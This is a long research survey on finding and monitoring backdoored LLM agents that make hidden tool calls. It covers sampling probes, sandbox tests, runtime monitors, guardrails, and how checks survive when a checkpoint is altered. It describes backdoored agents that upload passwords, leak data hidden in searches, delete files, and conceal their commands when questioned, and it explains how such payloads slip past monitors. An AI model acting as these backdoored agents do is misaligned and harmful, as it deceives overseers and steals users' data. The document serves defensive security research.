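Near a temperature (T) of 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Suppose an agent has just written the call the user asked for. At T = 1, it is 10,000 times as likely to stop as to start a second call. At T = 2, that ratio falls to its square root, 100, so the agent starts a second call about once in a hundred tries.

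If a backdoored agent makes the one unlikely choice to start a second call, that may be enough to produce the upload command, because training has made the rest of the command likely. A clean agent that started a second call would still need a long run of unlikely tokens to write the same command with the same address.

### How well the probe worked

Pallakonda and colleagues gave each backdoored model 1,000 ordinary requests without the trigger, and repeated them with ten random seeds at each temperature above 0. They used three seeds for the matched clean models. These are the shares of requests on which the models attempted the upload:

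| Temperature | 4B, fine-tuning only | 4B, with reinforcement learning | 8B, fine-tuning only | 8B, with reinforcement learning | Matched clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.00% to 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.30% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 2.04% | 0.98% to 1.60% | 2.54% | 1.94% to 2.20% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.96% | 2.06% to 2.48% | 4.12% | 3.78% to 4.08% | 0% |

The clean models' zeros at the two higher temperatures come from the 12,000 trials mentioned earlier. The most useful result concerns the 4B model that made no attempts at temperature 0. It would probably have passed ordinary testing, but at temperature 2.0 it attempted the upload on 2.06% of requests.

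At that rate, a tester needs few samples. By the sampling formula used earlier for behavioural tests, the chance that 200 independent samples all miss the payload is

(1 − 0.0206)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6%. With 100 samples it is 12%. The researchers' own rule is stricter, and flags a model if the payload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials. The hardest model to detect produced it 62 times, four times as often as the rule requires.

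However, the samples may not be independent. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports tests of 75 models with backdoors that produce text, each on 1,000 prompts without the trigger. The payloads that appeared were concentrated on a few prompts, some of which produced payloads in several models. Most of these prompts asked the model to transform something, for example by cleaning up code or decoding a cipher.

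Suppose 5% of requests cause all the leaks, each with a 41% chance per sample, so the average leak rate is still about 2.06%. A tester who samples 200 randomly chosen requests once each still misses the payload only 1.6% of the time. A tester who samples ten requests 20 times each misses it about 60% of the time, because that is the chance that none of the ten causes leaks. Testers should therefore use many different requests instead of repeating a few.

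Other backdoors may also leak less. In the same set of 75 models, 59 never produced the payload without the trigger, and the other 16 did so on at most 0.5% of prompts. Syros and colleagues trained their coding agents on matching examples without the trigger to prevent false triggers, and saw none in 11 of 12 combinations of model, payload and amount of poison. Nobody has shown that a high temperature would make models like these produce the payload.

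*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) gives a further reason for doubt. In models that describe what code does, raising the temperature as far as 1.2 had no significant effect on the false trigger rate. This doesn't directly contradict *SilentCall*, where the rates were also fairly low at 1.2 and rose mostly above it. But it leaves the evidence for the probe limited to one payload in two sizes of one model family.

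### Recognising a call nobody has described

The probe's main weakness is that Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the upload by searching for part of its address, which they had chosen and a real tester would not know. The researchers suggest that the classifier they built to monitor agents in use could recognise the call instead, but they did not test this.

This might not work well. On its own, the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of legitimate calls, so at a leak rate of 2% most of its alarms would be false. A high temperature also makes clean models behave oddly. At temperature 1.5, the clean 8B model made the requested call 77% of the time, down from 87.5% at temperature 0. The clean models' perfect record shows only that they never wrote one particular address, which is much easier than never writing a call that looks dangerous.

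A tester could look for repetition instead. Two hundred samples at a leak rate of 2.06% should contain about four uploads to the same address, in response to unrelated requests. Random mistakes would rarely repeat an address that often, so a tester who listed every destination that appeared in several unrelated tasks would probably notice this one without knowing it beforehand. Nobody appears to have tested this approach, and it would work less well if the attacker had trained the agent to vary the command.

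### Running the agent with simulated tools

A tester can try to create the condition that triggers the hidden tool call while the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can do no harm. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of agents that pass tasks to other agents, describes a convenient setup in which the sandbox answers each call with an invented result in the correct format, and the agent continues as if the call had worked.

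To test Alder's coding agent, the tester would ask it to list the containers on an imaginary server, then record the calls it makes. They would repeat the request with one thing changed, such as the date, the user's language, the account name, the agent's permissions or the text that a tool returns. If the agent makes one call when the date is in 2025 and adds an upload when it is in 2026, the tester has found both the backdoor and its trigger.

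This is a form of metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs for related inputs when testers can't say what the correct output is. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example of two paraphrases that should have received the same label from GPT-4 but didn't. For an agent, the rule might be that changing the date should not make it send data to a new address. Some differences are harmless. For example, an agent asked for today's logs should open a different file tomorrow. The tester can reduce false alarms by running the same tests on the public base model and ignoring differences that also appear there.

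These tests need a low temperature, unlike the random probe. At a temperature of 2.0, the attack success rate of one 4B model in *SilentCall* fell from 99.7% to 58.0%, even with the trigger present.

Comparing replies would be of little use. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained a version of Qwen3-8B to send out a secret at the start of any conversation where it had command-line access. They then asked it directly, in ten trials, whether it had run any commands, and none of its replies disclosed one. Comparing token probabilities is also unpromising, because Feng and colleagues found only small and inconsistent differences between clean and triggered runs of their agents.

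Haryati and Zychlinski ran the backdoored model in 45 combinations of tool-call format and sandbox condition. It behaved like a harmless chatbot when it had no command line, and wrote the same hidden command, character for character, whenever it had one. The unmodified base model never attempted the command in 24 runs. A company would have seen the command on the first run if it had given the model a command line and read the call log, but would have found nothing by testing it only as a chatbot.

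The same experiment shows why the sandbox should contain a fake secret and record network traffic from outside. When the researchers removed the secret or the network connection, the model still wrote the command, but nothing left the sandbox. A tester who looked only for stolen data would have missed the command. The command's success message was also unreliable. In five of the 25 runs where the secret could get out, the message didn't appear even though the data had been sent, so the researchers relied on the log of the server that handled the network lookups.

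Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that responded to a place name, a range of network addresses, French text or a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money in simulated tools. The backdoors succeeded on nearly 100% of triggered tasks and none of the untriggered ones, which suggests that testers should vary the language, style and details of their requests. Tests in casual English would have missed the French and formal-style triggers every time, but a single suitable request would have exposed either. The sandbox checked what had changed in the simulated accounts and files, which catches harmful calls even when their wording varies. However, the researchers knew each trigger, so they did not measure how often a tester would find one unaided.

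The sandbox should also match the harness that the company will use, even when testing for backdoors that aren't tied to a particular harness. When Syros and colleagues switched from Claude Code to Codex, another coding harness, their general backdoor's attack success rate fell from 97.0% to 37.3% in the smaller model and from 91.0% to 63.0% in the larger. Haryati and Zychlinski found that their model attacked after only two of six opening messages when the harness used a tool-call format that wasn't in the model's training.

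### What existing systems test

Several systems from 2026 have some of the necessary parts. *CART* (2026) gives an agent simulated files, email, databases and a command line, records its calls and flags dangerous ones. It includes a measure for delayed triggers, but it uses its planted secret to test whether the agent obeys malicious instructions in the material it reads. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) presents SafeAudit, which uses a language model to invent sequences of tool calls that could cause harm and varies the user's job and business situation. SafeAudit looks for unsafe behaviour in general and doesn't compare runs to find a hidden condition.

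*SkillSentry* (2026) tests skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, by running them in a sandbox. It flags a skill only if the skill caused the observed effect and the effect goes beyond what the skill is advertised to do. A checkpoint scanner could apply the same two criteria to an unexpected upload, but *SkillSentry* does not test weights.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how often testers find an unknown behaviour. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests. A language model acting as investigator questioned each one and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. On the models hardest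 to audit, the average over all tools was 22.2%.

None of the 14 behaviours was a hidden tool call, and every model had a behaviour to find, so the benchmark gives no false-positive rate. One behaviour resembled a backdoor, in that the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, but when it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to test. A sandbox tester could use the same technique to choose which settings to vary.

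A complete scanner for tool-call backdoors is still only a proposal, like the wide-ranging tests that Pallakonda and colleagues suggest. There appears to be no published benchmark that measures how often such a test finds an unknown trigger or flags a harmless agent.

### How many combinations?

Suppose a tester has ten settings to vary, with five possible values for each. Starting from one normal configuration and changing one setting at a time takes 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 runs per task. Testing every combination takes

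5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

runs per task. At a minute each, that is more than 18 years on one machine.

The 41 runs find any trigger that depends on a single listed value. They can miss a trigger that needs two values at once, such as a date in 2026 and an administrator's account, unless the normal configuration already includes one of them. Starting from the company's real configuration helps, because an attacker's extra conditions will often describe real users.

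A tester can find combined triggers in fewer runs by choosing all ten settings at random in every run. Any particular pair of values occurs together in one run in 25, so 200 runs would miss a two-part trigger only about 0.03% of the time, a three-part trigger 20% of the time and a four-part trigger 73% of the time. These figures assume that the agent attacks whenever the conditions are met. After seeing a suspicious call, the tester can change the settings back one by one to find out which ones caused it.

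All of this assumes the right value is on the list. Dates, languages and tools are easy to list, but an attacker can also choose an arbitrary phrase as the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that a tester could find a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" only by guessing it.

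## Can a monitor catch the tool call when it happens?

A runtime monitor can catch a harmful tool call before it runs if the call is plainly dangerous and unrelated to the user's request. Monitors have done much worse on calls that resemble an agent's normal work. Some of the defences that failed in published tests did not inspect the outgoing call.

A tester may never guess a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", but a monitor doesn't have to.

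### One call, two stages

Suppose a user asks Alder's coding agent which containers are running, and the agent lists them but also tries to upload the machine's passwords. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that would check each of these tool calls in up to two stages.

The first stage is a classifier with 66 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model has. It reads only the tool's name and arguments. It labels ordinary development work "safe", and labels risky actions that often have a good reason, such as deleting files or replacing keys, "warning". Calls that resemble known attacks, such as sending credentials to an outside server, are labeled "critical". The harness runs safe and warning calls immediately.

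The monitor holds a critical call while a larger language model, the judge, checks it against the conversation. The judge must determine whether the call serves the user's request or is a proportionate step towards it. Here the user asked only about containers, so the judge should reject the upload. If the judge's output is garbled, the monitor blocks the call.

The researchers tested this on 10,007 shell commands from their generated conversations, of which 3,181 were the malicious upload and 6,826 were legitimate.

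| Configuration | Uploads caught | False-positive rate | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Critical calls go to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Critical calls go to gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Critical calls go to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| Warning and critical calls go to Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 4.45% | 764 ms |

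The researchers recommend the second configuration. On its own, the classifier wrongly marked 1,116 legitimate calls as critical. The judge cleared about 89% of these and blocked the rest, so the combined false-positive rate is

0.1635 × 0.106 ≈ 0.0173

The same judge alone wrongly blocked 7.4% of legitimate calls. The combination does better than either part because it blocks a legitimate call only when both parts wrongly flag it. Sending warnings to the judge as well only added mistakes, since the classifier had already marked every upload as critical.

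The 520 ms average probably overstates the delay in normal use. The judge takes about 1.2 seconds per call, and it examined 42.9% of the test calls because almost a third of them were attacks. If nearly all calls were legitimate, about 16% would go to the judge and the average would be roughly 200 ms. The classifier takes about 29 ms on an ordinary processor.

### One payload, 3,181 times

The perfect detection rate is for a single payload, because all 3,181 malicious calls were the same upload command placed in different conversations. The classifier doesn't read the conversation, so it gave every call the same score of 0.9969, and its part of the test amounts to one trial repeated 3,181 times. Pallakonda and colleagues give no confidence interval for this reason, and say that performance on varied payloads is a separate question.

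The payload was also close to what the monitor was designed to find. The classifier had never seen this command, but its training labels were based on a definition of "critical" that includes credential theft and attacker-controlled destinations. The judge's instructions also list outside destinations and credentials as warning signs. The result therefore shows that the monitor can recognise a new example of a familiar attack, but gives little evidence of whether it would catch an agent that quietly weakens a security setting or changes a payment.

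Even the upload payload scored slightly below the highest-scoring legitimate call, which scored 0.9975. A threshold of 0.99 would reduce the classifier's false-positive rate to 5.0% and still catch every upload, but a threshold of 0.999 would catch none.

The judge can also undo a correct decision by the classifier. The smallest judge let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged, both in conversations where the user was asking about credentials for the same cloud storage service. In one, its output described the upload as a reasonable step. The larger judges blocked both uploads, but the smallest judge's mistakes suggest that an attack is hardest to spot when it resembles what the user is doing.

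The judge's accuracy also depends on its sampling temperature. In an earlier test at 1.0, the software's default, detection was lower, at 73%, and the false-positive rate was higher, at 29%. The judge's explanations were not always reliable. In one case Qwen3.5-2B correctly blocked the upload but cited a destination that did not appear in the call, which could mislead someone reviewing the alert.

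### Seventeen thousand false alarms

A false-positive rate of 1.73% sounds low, but real attacks are presumably rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million legitimate calls and ten malicious ones, and the monitor catches all ten. It will also flag 17,300 legitimate calls. With A attacks, L legitimate calls, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, the share of alerts that are real is

dA / (dA + fL) = 10 / (10 + 17,300) ≈ 0.06%

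Staff would have to examine about 1,731 alerts for each real attack, or about 671 with gpt-5-nano as the judge. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.001%. A test with 6,826 legitimate calls is too small to establish a rate that low, because even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.04%.

The company could block flagged calls automatically instead of asking staff to review them, but this would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If errors were independent, an agent that made 50 calls during a task would have a 58% chance of at least one being wrongly blocked. Users might respond by approving everything. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that even without a monitor, people who start by reviewing each call will switch to automatic approval once the agent has proved reliable.

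The calculation is less discouraging if the attacks come from one compromised model. After its trigger date, the agent in *SilentCall* attempts the upload on nearly every request, so the company would soon see hundreds of alerts with the same unfamiliar address, a pattern that would be obvious if alerts were grouped by destination. But the first upload already contains the passwords, so the monitor has to block it before a pattern emerges.

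The company could also reduce false alarms by approving commands it uses often. The classifier's 1,116 mistakes involved only 544 different commands. Some were harmless diagnostic commands that the classifier should have recognised. Others, such as scheduling a recurring job or changing permissions on shared storage, resemble attacks. Only the conversation shows whether the user wanted them.

### Comparing the request, the plan and the action

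A monitor can check whether the agent is doing what it said it would do, rather than whether a call looks dangerous. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence of this kind called ReAgent. It works with agents that write a short "thought" before each action, and uses the suspect model itself to make two comparisons.

In the first check, the model compares the action at each step with the thought that came before it. If the thought is about searching a log file and the action deletes files, ReAgent reports a possible backdoor.

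The second check runs when the task is finished. The model reads all the agent's thoughts, reconstructs the request that would explain them, and compares it with what the user asked. An agent that plans the deletion openly will pass the first check, but the reconstructed request will include a deletion that the user never mentioned.

These checks put the attacker in a difficult position, because hiding the payload from the thoughts exposes it to the first check and including it exposes it to the second. Li and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on three tasks, each with agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B:

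| Task | Payload | Attacks missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing files | Deletes text files | 24% to 47% | 3% to 6% |
| Managing a database | Deletes rows from the table being updated | 2% to 33% | 5% to 10% |
| Online shopping | Always buys Adidas sneakers | 10% to 48% | 12% to 24% |

(The paper calls the share of missed attacks the "attack success rate", which elsewhere means how often the payload appears.)

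ReAgent did far better than having the agent rephrase the request before starting, which left 46% to 99% of attacks undetected. But it still missed up to a third of database deletions and nearly half of file deletions, which is a serious weakness because a single deletion can cause serious damage.

The second check also comes too late to prevent anything, because it runs only after the task is complete and the files are gone. It was the more effective of the two against agents that mentioned the payload in their thoughts. A harness could instead run it before each risky call, using the thoughts written so far. The researchers did not test this approach, which would give the model less to work from.

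In the shopping task, a user asks for sneakers and the backdoored agent buys Adidas sneakers, so neither its plan nor its action contradicts the request. Only a comparison with a clean agent, which would have considered other brands, reveals the attack. ReAgent still caught many of these purchases, sometimes because "Adidas" appeared in the reconstructed request but not in the original. Such small differences also occur in honest runs, which helps explain the high false-positive rate. In one case, the user set a $40 limit and the reconstruction said "within my price range", which the model could treat as inconsistent.

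In one comparison, asking the model to explain its verdict reduced the false-positive rate from 38% to 6% and the share of missed attacks from 14% to 10%.

### Looking for unusually probable words

Some defences for chat models look for backdoors by running a reference model alongside the suspect model and finding words to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability. A memorised payload should stand out because the reference model never learned it.

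Feng and colleagues tried this on agents that plan, use tools and retrieve information over many steps. It separated clean runs from attacked ones only modestly better than guessing. They say this is because an agent may show a harmful effect several steps after the trigger, mixed with ordinary reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results.

Their choice of attacks may matter just as much. Most of the attacks planted text in the agent's plans, memory or tools and did not change its weights. A reference model that read the same text might find the harmful action just as likely, which would leave little difference to detect. A backdoor in the weights should be easier to detect. In *SilentCall*, the backdoored model wrote the upload on almost every triggered request, while the matched clean model never did. The method might therefore work on such backdoors, but the defender would have to run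 a second model, and nobody appears to have tested it on them.

### Guardrails built for other dangers

Many companies would probably use a ready-made guardrail rather than train a monitor. Boisvert and colleagues tested two, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, on their backdoored agents, which sent private data to an attacker's server. Each guardrail inspected what the agent read and what it did, and ended the task if it found a problem.

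On the τ-Bench shopping tasks, the agents leaked data in every triggered run, with or without a guardrail. On WebArena's websites, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 93.9% and Granite Guardian to 95.2%. When agents trained on shopping tasks handled airline bookings instead, LlamaFirewall lowered the smaller agent's rate from 54.6% to 36.8%, but the larger agent's rate was 98.1% without it and 99.1% with it.

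The settings help explain these failures. LlamaFirewall was set to look for malicious instructions, insecure code and hidden characters, and Granite Guardian for jailbreaks and harmful or unethical content. The leak was a correctly formatted call to a tool the agent had permission to use, so it fit none of those categories.

Safety classifiers had similar trouble when the researchers used them to screen training data before it reached the agent. When the attacker had poisoned the data directly, none of the four classifiers flagged more than 8% of the poisoned examples. One also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench examples because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that a customer-service agent routinely handles.

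Boisvert and colleagues then asked three general-purpose models to judge the agents' actions:

| Judge | Leaks caught, WebArena | False-positive rate, WebArena | Leaks caught, τ-Bench | False-positive rate, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

The researchers conclude that a call to an outside server can be harmless or malicious depending on the user's goal and the agent's earlier actions. That is reasonable, but the gap between the benchmarks has two other likely causes. The instructions for WebArena, unlike those for τ-Bench, told the judges to look for attempts to send data out. The researchers also gave the web agent its ability to call an outside server, so legitimate web tasks probably seldom used it. A judge that objected to every such call could have done very well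 on WebArena without using the context.

The strongest of the three models missed over 70% of the leaks on both benchmarks, so using a more capable model as the judge does not guarantee a better monitor.

### The weight-based monitor that flagged everything

Boisvert and colleagues also tested a monitor that Zhong and Raghunathan built from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's. The monitor flags internal activity outside the range seen in ordinary conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan reported a false-positive rate below 1.2%.

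The monitor caught every attack when tested on the backdoored agents, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. A monitor that flags everything would also catch every attack, so the perfect detection rate is not evidence that this one can recognise a backdoor.

The problem was the conversations used to set the normal range. For τ-Bench, the researchers used 1,000 clean training examples, mostly from a general collection of tool-use conversations, so the airline tasks looked abnormal. For WebArena, they used 10,000 recordings of another agent working on the same websites, but even these were too different.

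The limit on the monitor's false-positive rate assumes that the normal range comes from the same kind of conversation that the monitor will check later. It also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 directions and only 1,000 conversations, the limit would be 200%, which doesn't restrict the rate. A company could collect better data by recording its own agent for a few weeks, provided the trigger didn't appear during that time.

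### A leak disguised as a search

An agent can also hide stolen data in a routine tool call. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained three models with 7 to 20 billion weights to leak user data when they see ordinary words from a particular field, such as the names of two streaming programs in one question. The agent looks up what it has stored about the user, encodes it, and includes it in a request to a server that poses as a documentation site. The user still receives a helpful answer. The models did this on over 94% of triggered requests.

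The researchers tested several defences that companies use when an agent retrieves documents. Rerankers sort search results and discard the less relevant ones, while NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard look for malicious instructions in the text that remains. These are the shares of the attacker's responses that still reached the agent:

| Response from the attacker's server | After reranking | After reranking and NeMo Guardrails | After reranking and LLM Guard |
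|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| With an open request for more personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| With the request disguised as information | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

The filters blocked most of the open requests, which are the kind of text they are designed to detect. They could not stop the leak, because they examined the server's response and the stolen data had already left in the request to the server. Even blocking every response would have prevented only the follow-up, in which the server steers the agent into asking the user for more details.

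Zhang and Pei estimate that the follow-up could reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details within five exchanges. They calculated this from separately measured success rates and assumed that the user always cooperates. If the chance that the user keeps cooperating and the trigger stays in the conversation is only 50% at each exchange, the estimate falls to 2.6.

These tests show that filters on incoming text don't stop data from going out. The researchers did not test a monitor on outgoing calls, so the results don't show whether one would fail. They recommend several outgoing checks but leave testing them to future work. These include a list of approved servers, alerts for long encoded strings, and a rule that an agent that has read private memory can't contact an arbitrary server without special permission.

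### Why some payloads are caught and others missed

The payloads differ in how dangerous the call looks on its own, and the defences differ in what they examined:

| Payload | Does the call look dangerous on its own? | What the defence examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading passwords (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Yes | The call, then the conversation | All caught |
| Deleting files or rows (Li and colleagues) | Yes | The request, thoughts and actions | 53% to 98% caught |
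| Choosing one brand (Li and colleagues) | No | The request, thoughts and actions | 52% to 90% caught, with many false alarms |
| Sending private data through a permitted tool (Boisvert and colleagues) | Only in context | Observations and actions, for general signs of harm | Guardrails missed nearly all |
| Hiding private data in a search (Zhang and Pei) | Only if someone notices the encoded text | The response | Nobody checked the call |

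The rows come from different experiments, so the table can't show which defence is best. It does suggest that the excellent result for *SilentCall* depended on an easily detected payload as well as a good design. A legitimate task rarely involves collecting every password on a machine and sending them elsewhere, but a customer may well ask an agent to send their address to another system.

The design probably helped too. The judge in *SilentCall* reads the user's request and has instructions to question outside destinations, so it might catch the leaks that the ready-made guardrails missed. But it reads only the calls that the classifier marks as critical. The classifier was trained on shell commands, file operations and emails, so it might label a web search safe and not pass it to the judge.

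A fixed rule that lets the agent contact only approved servers avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how innocent a call looks. A request to an unknown documentation site fails however the agent words it. The rule has to be specific, though. The upload in *SilentCall* went to a storage address on a widely used cloud service, so a company that approved the whole service would have let it through. The rule also won't stop an agent from deleting files or buying the wrong shoes.

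### Attacks spread over many steps

Checking calls one at a time could miss an attack whose parts look harmless separately. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that several cooperating agents carry out without detecting it. Four corrupted tools each add a piece of an encrypted program to their output. After the agents finish, a separate program controlled by the attacker collects the pieces from the agents' memory, decrypts them and runs the result.

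The backdoor in this study is in the tools, and the agents' weights are clean. The study is still one of the few to measure whether a monitor that reads a whole trace does better than one that reads a single step.

The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five open-weight models. In 1,101 runs no piece of the program appeared, in 553 some pieces appeared but the attack failed, and in 428 the attack succeeded. After each step, their detector reads the whole run so far and updates its estimate. It flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, usually with about twelve steps left in the run, and raised false alarms in about 1% of the runs without any pieces. The false-alarm rate was higher for the failed attacks, though many operators would want to know about those too.

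Reading the whole trace turned out to matter less than the researchers had expected. A detector that saw only the latest tool result caught just as many attacks. Encrypted text is easy to recognise because it looks random, which entropy measures. If pᵢ is the share of character i in a text, the entropy per character is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A long random string that uses 64 different characters equally often has an entropy of log₂ 64 = 6 bits per character. Ordinary text has lower entropy because some characters are much more common than others. The detector relied heavily on entropy and on the length of the added text.

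Without such clues, the detector raised its alarms later, and a detector trained on one set of tools worked much worse on another. Earlier steps helped the detector only when it could no longer spot the added text by its length. Detectors that looked for unsafe behaviour in general could not tell successful attacks from safe runs, because the agents behaved normally throughout.

The twelve-step warning also depends on this attack doing no harm until the run is over, which lets a trusted part of the system stop the run before the attacker's program collects the pieces. The upload in *SilentCall* does its damage in one call, so a monitor has only the moment between the agent writing the call and the harness running it to stop it.

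A backdoored model could in principle combine the two approaches by leaking a password a few characters at a time through ordinary-looking searches. Each search might pass a monitor that checks calls separately, and the fragments would be too short for an entropy test to measure much. Fernandez Arias and colleagues warn that a model backdoored during fine-tuning may not leave the kind of statistical trace their detector uses.

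## Does a check still hold after a checkpoint is altered?

A check covers only the exact files it was run on. Quantising, merging or fine-tuning a checkpoint breaks its signature and makes earlier scans and tests only indirect evidence about the new version. Defenders can also alter a model to try to remove a backdoor they haven't found. This often works in experiments, but defenders who don't know the trigger can't tell whether it has worked.

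### The file people check and the file they run

Suppose Alder publishes its coding agent at full precision, signs it and has a laboratory test it. Many people who run the agent at home will use a quantised copy that a stranger made. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* reports that Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, most of them quantised copies.

Alder's signature doesn't match the altered copy, so a user who checks it can detect the change. A scan report or test score for the original doesn't reveal the change, and anyone can paste it onto the copy's page. If a behavioural attestation includes the original's hash, users can detect the mismatch by comparing that hash with the hash of their own file.

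### What quantisation does to a scan or a test

A clean scan of Alder's original can't show that the copy is clean, because whoever made the copy could have trained a backdoor into it. Even a copy made in good faith needs its own tests, because some backdoors become active only after a change such as quantisation. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports this for models with about one billion weights.

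A defender may not be able to scan the quantised copy directly because, according to *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), most defences expect full-precision weights and don't work directly on the integers in a quantised file. A defender who still has the original could compare the two files for differences too large or too regular to come from rounding. This would expose a crude change but might miss a subtle one, just as modelDNA misclassified a light fine-tune as a quantised copy.

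A company can avoid much of this trouble by downloading Alder's signed original and quantising it on its own computers. It then doesn't have to trust a stranger's copy, though it still has to trust Alder. It should run its behavioural tests on the quantised version, since that is the one it will use.

A scan that finds a backdoor is more likely to remain valid than one that finds nothing. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B that made it comply with harmful requests, and then altered the model in several ordinary ways. These are the shares of 99 triggered requests that the model did not refuse:

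| Change to the backdoored model | Trigger: a random string | Trigger: Shakespearean style | Trigger: a sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| Half of the adapter's weights set to zero | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests | 58% | 88% | 24% |

Quantisation barely weakened the backdoors. If someone finds a backdoor in Alder's original, users should assume that the quantised copies have it too until somebody tests them.

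### Merging and further fine-tuning

Merging a backdoored model with clean weights can weaken the backdoor, but the result is hard to predict. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Fine-Mixing, which blends a suspect model with its clean pretrained weights and then fine-tunes the result on clean data. Across three models and three triggers, attack success rates fell from at least 88% to between 1% and 53%.

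In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small clean adaptation of a model and merged it with the backdoored one. They also added harmless background information to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Together these steps cut attack success by up to 98%. But the method was designed for customers who had paid someone else to train a model on their data and could use some of that data to train the clean version. Someone who downloads Alder's agent has no such data.

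People who merge models to improve performance usually aren't trying to dilute a backdoor, and may give the backdoored parent a large share of the merge. Scanning each parent therefore doesn't replace scanning the merged model.

Fine-tuning is just as unpredictable. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, attacks still succeeded an average of 41% of the time in a Mistral model and about 90% in Llama and Qwen models after fine-tuning on clean data alone. The base-model backdoors of Boisvert and colleagues and many of those in *Sleeper Agents* also survived further training.

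Fine-tuning can also invalidate a good test result when no attacker is involved. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that as few as 100 harmless training examples can severely weaken a model's safety behaviour. *SafeTune* (2026) describes the same effect across several families of open-weight models, including models trained with LoRA. These findings mostly concern whether a model refuses harmful requests, but an agent's habit of ignoring malicious instructions in a web page might weaken in the same way.

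A model that passes safety tests can also become unsafe after a small internal change. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes models that looked as safe as their originals in every ordinary audit the researchers tried. In one of them, a Gemma model, a 6% change at one middle layer raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to 96%. The researchers had made these models fragile on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

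In practice, a checkpoint should be retested after each change. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends doing this even after harmless fine-tuning, in every language the model will serve, including languages absent from the training data. By the same reasoning, an agent should be retested with the dates, tools and permissions it will encounter in use.

### When the weights stay the same

An altered chat template can change how an agent behaves even if its weights stay the same. The altered files in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

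A check or signature that covers only the weights would not distinguish between the clean and altered versions of such a file. But templates are easier to inspect than weights because they are short programs that a person can read. The same study found only 3,130 different templates among Hugging Face's GGUF files. A hub could review each of these once and then flag any file whose template was new or didn't match the one its original publisher released.

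The harness can also change an agent's behaviour, so, as Matsuoka argues, testing a checkpoint in a chat window can't certify how it will behave in another harness. If a company adds a plug-in to Alder's agent, the checkpoint keeps the same hash, but the laboratory never tested that combination. A useful attestation would record the template, system prompt, tools and harness version along with the hash of the weights.

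### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor, a defender might try fine-tuning designed to remove one. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested such a method on agents with hidden tool calls. The defender first installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

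The researchers installed an original backdoor, such as one that deleted files when the user was in Reykjavik. They then added a defensive backdoor with a different trigger and a different action, and measured how the agent responded to the original trigger:

| Outcome after the first step | Response to the original trigger | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The original action almost never occurs, and the agent no longer reliably recognises the trigger | 56 |
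| Rerouted | The original action almost never occurs, but the agent still recognises the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly preserved | The result falls between the other categories | 10 |
| Persistent | The original action still occurs at least half the time | 15 |
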